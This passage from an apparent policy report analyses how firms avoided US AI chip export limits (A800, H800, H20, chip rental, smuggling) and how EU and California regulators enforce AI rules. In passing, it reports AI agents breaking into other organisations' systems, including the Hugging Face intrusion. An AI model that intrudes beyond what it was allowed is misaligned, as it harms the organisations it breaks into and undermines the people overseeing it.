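In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The main limit covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

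Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but slower links. In 2023 it released the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip, the H100.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Processing score | October 2022 limit | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | Restricted | Restricted |
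| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | Allowed | Allowed |

The word "and" made the rule easy to avoid, because a chip had to fail only one of the two conditions to fall outside it. Limiting link speed was reasonable, since developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links waste time. But engineers can reduce the delay by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was close to the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

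In October 2023 the department dropped link speed from the test and restricted any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also began to measure *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. A lower tier of restrictions generally started at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for denser chips.

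Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, which is 1.3% below 2,400. For training, the new limit did much of what the government wanted, since the H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing power. But the H20 can read its memory faster than the H100 can, which matters a great deal when a trained model generates answers. The 2023 limits didn't cover memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to chips with similar memory or link speeds.

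Nvidia has maintained that it complied with the law. It said the A800 met the government's clear test for export and that nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. This is a fair defence, because a government that publishes a limit tells companies what they may sell, and if it had wanted to stop all sales of AI chips to China it could have said so. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day".

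The A800 and H800 are loopholes in the sense used here, because they met the wording of the limit but still let China train advanced models. The evidence is grade 4, since Nvidia openly presented the A800 as an alternative for customers who could no longer buy the A100. The H20 is a weaker case, because Nvidia cut most of the processing power that the rule targeted.

Washington agreed to license the H20 again in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chip designers can now design chips to stay just under those limits. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the most advanced chips remain banned.

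The tightening concerns rented chips. As TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in another country. No chip entered China, so controls on physical exports didn't apply. This is an example of the fourth sign in the table above, activity moved elsewhere.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against it. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users, ABC News reports. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of re-export. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that data centres and exporters must check whether anyone in an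 embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Using a shell company in Singapore therefore shouldn't be enough to escape the rule, though the data centre will have to find out who owns or controls the shell company.

Smuggling, unlike designing or renting within the limits, breaks the law on any reading. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through its territory to Malaysia. According to the US government, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. No court has ruled on the allegations. Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, so its business could involve both lawful rental and unlawful diversion.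 A regulator needs a better definition to stop the rental and more inspectors to stop the diversion.

### What enforcers have published so far

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

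*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 developers received such requests. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or hadn't published the required summary of their training data. The requests sent over missing summaries are a good example of using missing filings as a sign of possible avoidance.

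Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the EU AI Office questioned the two companies about their models' intrusions into other organisations, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman had said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

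Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. One likely reason is that the Act has a gap for models not yet placed on the market, and at least one of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased. The answers to the requests could therefore lead to the first official interpretation of that gap. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work on 16 November. By early December, there was no publicly known fine under the rules for general-purpose models, or decision that a developer had broken them.

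California's record has the same gap. The state is not publicly known to have collected a penalty under SB 53 or published a conclusion about the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* that it had demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and was monitoring industry-wide compliance with state law. The lawsuit followed in November, under more general laws.

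The complaint shows how hard it is to monitor a developer from outside. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Boone reports that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to. If an Attorney General with subpoena powers struggles to get a complete list of incidents, a researcher who relies on published reports is unlikely to get one.

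Both authorities acted mainly after accidents that had already made the news. A firm that quietly keeps a model below a threshold, or calls it a pilot project, causes no such accident, so the lack of official findings of avoidance is weak evidence that firms aren't avoiding these laws.

### Getting findings back into the text

A regulator that finds a loophole still has to get the rule changed, and the chip controls show how long this can take. Nvidia announced the A800 within about a month of the October 2022 rule, but the department did not close the gap until October 2023. The H20 went on sale in early 2024 and stayed outside the licence requirement until April 2025. The delay was even longer for rented chips. A bill to cover remote access was before Congress in 2025, and the House passed it, but the department acted first.

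When the department did act, it used an "interim final rule", which takes effect without prior public consultation. Johnson reports that it relied on a 2018 export control law for the power to do this. An agency without such a power may lose in court, as the Treasury did when it skipped consultation to close a tax loophole used by Liberty Global. Skipping consultation also means that affected firms can't point out mistakes before the rule takes effect. A legislature could allow urgent changes but make them expire after, say, a year unless the agency has consulted the public by then.

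Review dates ensure that officials check for avoidance even when there has been no scandal. The yearly review of SB 53's definitions must start by January 2027. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a general review by August 2029. That is a long time in this field, although the Commission can adjust the compute threshold sooner. A review works better if the law specifies the data that officials must examine, such as the number of models in each band of compute and the number of filings of each type, because otherwise they may rely on the industry's own account.

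Whistleblowers can reveal why a company made a decision, which statistics can't show. For example, an engineer may know that a manager stopped a training run to stay below a threshold. But SB 53 mainly protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, so an engineer who reports that a company is following the law's wording while defeating its purpose might have no protection. Legislators could extend protection to employees who confidentially tell the regulator how a company stays outside a rule. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymised summary of whistleblower reports, which could describe such tactics.

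**Published decisions** let lawmakers fix unclear wording for everyone after a single case. If the AI Office privately persuades a developer that a paid "preview" counts as a release, other developers don't learn of it and lawmakers don't know that the wording was in doubt. Decisions that a firm did *not* break the law are just as useful to drafters. California's conclusion that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't meet the reporting threshold showed legislators exactly which sentence to amend. SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later rules, as Singer and colleagues point out in *Trust but Verify*, and this conclusion is some of the best evidence it has produced.

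The right response depends on what the regulator finds. Suppose the AI Office writes to the developers of the nine models in the earlier example and finds that three developers cut their training runs to avoid the systemic-risk duties. Lowering the threshold to 8 × 10^24 would cover their models, but it would also cover those of six developers that had done nothing wrong, and the next cluster might form just below the new threshold. The Commission could instead designate the three models, if they are capable enough to meet the Act's standard. In California, responding to the same finding would require the legislature to act.
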